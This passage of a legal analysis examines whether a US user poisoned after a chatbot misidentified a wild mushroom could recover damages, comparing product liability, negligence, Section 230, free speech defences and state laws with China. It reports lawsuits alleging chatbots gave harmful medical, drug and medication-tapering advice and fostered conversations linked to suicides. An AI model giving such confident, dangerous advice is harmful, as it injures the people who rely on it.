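In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against two mushroom enthusiasts who had sued Putnam, the American publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. In 1988 they had gone foraging with the book, eaten what they picked and become so ill that both needed liver transplants. They said the book misdescribed the deadliest species.

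The federal appeals court held that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not, because product liability law deals with tangible things such as tyres and insecticides. The judges also worried about free speech, since some authors would stop writing if they had to pay for injuries however careful they had been. The readers proposed limiting the rule to instructions for dangerous activities, but the court thought nobody could draw such a line.

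The readers' best argument was that the guide was like an aeronautical chart, which several courts had treated as a product. The Ninth Circuit replied that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, while the guide was more like a book on how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a tool. A chatbot is hard to classify this way because it is software designed to produce prose.

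The negligence claim also failed. The court held that a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate. Putnam also had no duty to warn readers about errors, since it could not have known about them without checking.

This second holding is less of an obstacle for the chatbot user. Putnam bought finished copies of the guide from a British company and neither wrote nor edited it. A chatbot provider runs the system that composes the answer, so it looks more like an author than a publisher. The decision is also only a federal court's interpretation of California law, which California's own courts need not follow.

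### Suing over the design

People who sue over chatbots usually challenge the software's design instead of its words, to avoid the ruling in the mushroom guide case. The best-known example concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months in intense conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a judge in the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims continue. At that stage a court assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether the app had caused the death.

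Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. The judge held that it was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, and the characters' imitation of human mannerisms. The judge drew on an earlier Florida ruling against Lyft, in which a court treated the ride company's app as a product because the claimant said it had distracted a driver.

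The distinction suits these cases better than it suits the mushroom case. An app can distract a driver whatever its text says, but the user in the mushroom case fell ill because they believed what the text said. The user would have to argue that the defect was a missing safeguard, such as a check against a species database. A sceptical judge might still see that as a complaint about a wrong idea.

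The user can find a counterargument in the mushroom guide case itself. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a faulty compass is a defective product even though it injures its owner only by leading them over a cliff. A foraging app looks a lot like a compass. A general chatbot is closer to the guide, though I doubt every judge would agree.

If a California court did accept the design claim, the user would have less to prove. Once they showed that the design caused the injury, the provider could have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That would probably be difficult, because there seems to be little benefit in using a short typed description to tell people that a wild mushroom is safe to eat.

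The Middle District of Florida also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. She alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and played a substantial part in integrating it. An allegation that the app used technology similar to what Google had made publicly available would not have been enough. On that reasoning, a supplier that helps a hiking app integrate its model may be liable for a defect, while a developer that only publishes a model has a better defence.

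### Warnings, carelessness and reliance

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. The user must show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. The Middle District of Florida noted that this claim fails if the person never read the existing warning or already knew the risk. The provider would point to the notice under its chat window. The user could reply that they knew chatbots make mistakes, but not that this one often confused death caps with edible species.

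Negligence requires proof that the provider owed a duty of care and broke it. In Garcia, the judge accepted that there was a duty because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. A court could say the same of a chatbot that millions of people ask about food. But the judge in Garcia was ruling on a preliminary motion under Florida law, and a California judge might prefer the rule for publishers.

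The defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI* shows how much warnings and reliance can matter. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely described the suit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. The journalist had received a warning that ChatGPT could not open the link he gave it, and the interface carried general warnings about errors. The journalist soon established that the accusation was false and did not publish it. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, two days before the ruling in Garcia's case.

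The Georgia court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and no harm to Walters, who admitted he had suffered none. Walters had argued that releasing a system known to hallucinate was careless in itself. The court rejected this because it would make OpenAI liable no matter how much care it took.

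The mushroom user has a much stronger case than Walters on reliance and harm, because the user believed the answer and went to hospital. Liang, whose chatbot gave the wrong location for a university campus, had the same weakness as Walters. The warnings are also less decisive in an injury claim. In defamation they help to show what a reader would understand, but here the issue is whether a general notice was a sufficient precaution against poisoning. The finding on carelessness is a bigger problem for the user, who would need to name a specific safeguard and not just complain that the model hallucinates.

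### The suits over self-harm and health advice

Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling on whether the app was a product. The parties did not make the terms public.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). One judge in San Francisco can therefore handle the preliminary questions they share. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since retired.

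At least one federal case is proceeding separately from those in San Francisco. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, because the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims. The San Francisco cases were still undecided at the start of December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) described families waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

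The suits over health advice are closer to the mushroom case, because the complaint is that someone followed an answer and came to harm:

- A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).
- The family of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose, blames advice about drugs. A statement in Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* accuses OpenAI of knowing that people used ChatGPT as "a de facto medical triage system".
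- The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued in October 2026. They say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

These are allegations, and OpenAI may dispute both what ChatGPT wrote and whether it caused the harm, but they show how differently US claimants approach a general chatbot. In China, a provider can avoid many medical rules by not describing its service as medical, whereas Nelson's family wants the court to look at how people actually used the product and what the company knew about that use. The parents of the woman with epilepsy go further and argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. As in China, the difficulty is that licensing rules were written for people, but if that argument fails, the parents can still rely on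 negligence.

### Does Section 230 protect the provider?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". A forum is therefore generally not liable in the United States for a false foraging tip that a member posts, even after a complaint. China's notice-and-removal rule protects platforms less.

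The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A company whose model writes a new sentence about a mushroom seems to fit that definition. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection, and the law's original sponsors have taken the same view, but neither his remark nor their opinion is binding on courts.

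Providers can argue that a model only rearranges what other people wrote, in response to a question the user chose. This argument is reasonable when a chatbot quotes a foraging website word for word and links to it, but unconvincing when the model invents the identification, because then there is no other author to hold responsible. National Law Review predicts that AI companies will raise the defence, though Character Technologies did not use it when it tried to have Garcia's case dismissed.

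Cases about other online services suggest that the outcome depends on what the claim is about. In September 2026 a federal judge held that Section 230 barred claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while it carried other people's fraudulent investment apps (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). But *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge rejected the Section 230 defence in suits over harm to young users' mental health and sent three cases to trial. Section 230 should be less likely to bar a claim about an AI provider's own design and its own model's words than the claims in either of these examples.

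### Is the answer protected speech?

The First Amendment's protection of free speech may be the stronger defence. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's output, so it did not have to claim that software has rights or that every reply expressed the company's opinion. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, finds a great deal of precedent supporting the company. Courts have regularly dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

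The Middle District of Florida accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which are protected, without explaining how they were alike. The judge quoted Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question about whether a person who leaves a decision to a language model has made an expressive choice at all.

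*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free speech organisation FIRE, calls this analysis cursory. The criticism is partly fair, because readers can learn from a text regardless of who or what wrote it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early victories like Garcia's may give claimants false hope. The free speech argument has since come up in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow told a federal court in October 2026 that the First Amendment did not protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

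Even if a chatbot's answers are speech, the provider of the mushroom answer would not automatically win. Courts hold doctors and lawyers liable for careless advice to patients and clients, and an answer to one person about the mushroom in front of them is more like that advice than like a book. I think a free speech defence would most likely rule out liability without fault but leave some room for negligence claims, which would put the user in roughly the same position as in China.

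The person who bought a worthless share would have little chance of recovering the loss under any of these theories. The Ninth Circuit listed earlier cases in which investors could not recover losses caused by inaccurate financial publications. US courts, like Chinese ones, are generally reluctant to compensate purely financial harm caused by carelessness.

### Regulators and state laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about what an AI service can do. In 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company paid $193,000. Like a Chinese market regulator, the FTC can more easily prove that an advertisement was false than that a provider took too little care over an answer.

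CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had since subpoenaed two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Such an inquiry may end without a case.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, according to Rinkerman (2026). Chinese regulators have published no comparable case against a provider over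 the quality of its advice.

Several states have also passed laws on AI in health. Illinois bars AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and Nevada bars companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care. California bars AI products from suggesting that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Another California law lets people sue companion chatbot operators for breaking its safety rules. These laws would do little for someone who asked a general chatbot about a mushroom.

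A different California law, AB 316, could help that user. Since January 2026, the law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The provider can still argue that the user described the mushroom wrongly or that nobody could have foreseen the error. In China, by contrast, judges weigh the system's autonomy as one factor under the 2026 Opinions.

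The federal government has tried to limit such state laws. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. Goldman noted that the moratorium's effect on injury suits would have depended on its final wording. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and ordinary negligence law, which applies to everyone, is a less obvious target than a law written for AI.

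### The United States and China compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Usually filing or registration | None for a general chatbot |
| Who decides a claim for damages | Judges, sometimes with lay assessors | Often a jury |
| Basis of liability | Fault | Fault, or a product defect if the court accepts that theory |
| Evidence held by the provider | The user can ask the court to obtain it | Each side can demand relevant documents from the other |
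| Compensation | Mostly itemised losses, with a formula for death | A jury's estimate, including pain and suffering; punitive damages in extreme cases |
| Variation within the country | One Civil Code, applied by many courts | Different rules in each state |

As in Germany, no official file records what the provider promised to check. The user would have to find out through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question the other's witnesses under oath.

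Discovery is probably a US user's biggest practical advantage over a user in China. The user could ask for test results on mushrooms, earlier complaints and internal messages about whether to add a safeguard. Courts can also move quickly. In a case about an alleged stalker, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to hand over the man's chat logs within days (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). But discovery is expensive, and the provider could also demand the user's other conversations to show that the user knew better.

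Awards can be far larger in the US. A California jury could decide how much to award for the pain of a liver transplant, in addition to hospital bills and lost wages. Lawyers often take such cases for a share of the award, which lets people sue without paying in advance, but few would accept a claim for a short illness that cost 3,000 dollars. For a small claim, a user in China who pays a 50-yuan court fee may be better off.

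The user's case may never reach a jury. OpenAI's US terms, for example, require private arbitration for most disputes unless the user opts out in time. Relatives suing over a death may be able to argue that they never agreed to those terms.

The result also depends on where the user lives. Suppose a jury values the injury at 200,000 dollars and finds that the user was partly to blame for eating the mushroom. In a negligence claim, the user would receive:

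| State | User 40% to blame | User 60% to blame |
|---|---|---|
| California | 120,000 dollars | 80,000 dollars |
| Florida | 120,000 dollars | Nothing |
| Alabama | Nothing | Nothing |

California reduces the award in proportion to the user's fault. Florida does the same but bars claims by anyone more than half at fault, and Alabama generally bars claims by anyone whose own carelessness contributed to the harm. A Chinese court would also reduce the award, but no fixed share of fault would bar the claim. Someone who eats a wild mushroom because a chatbot said it was safe is likely to bear much of the blame, so in some states the rule on shared fault could matter more than whether a chatbot is a product.
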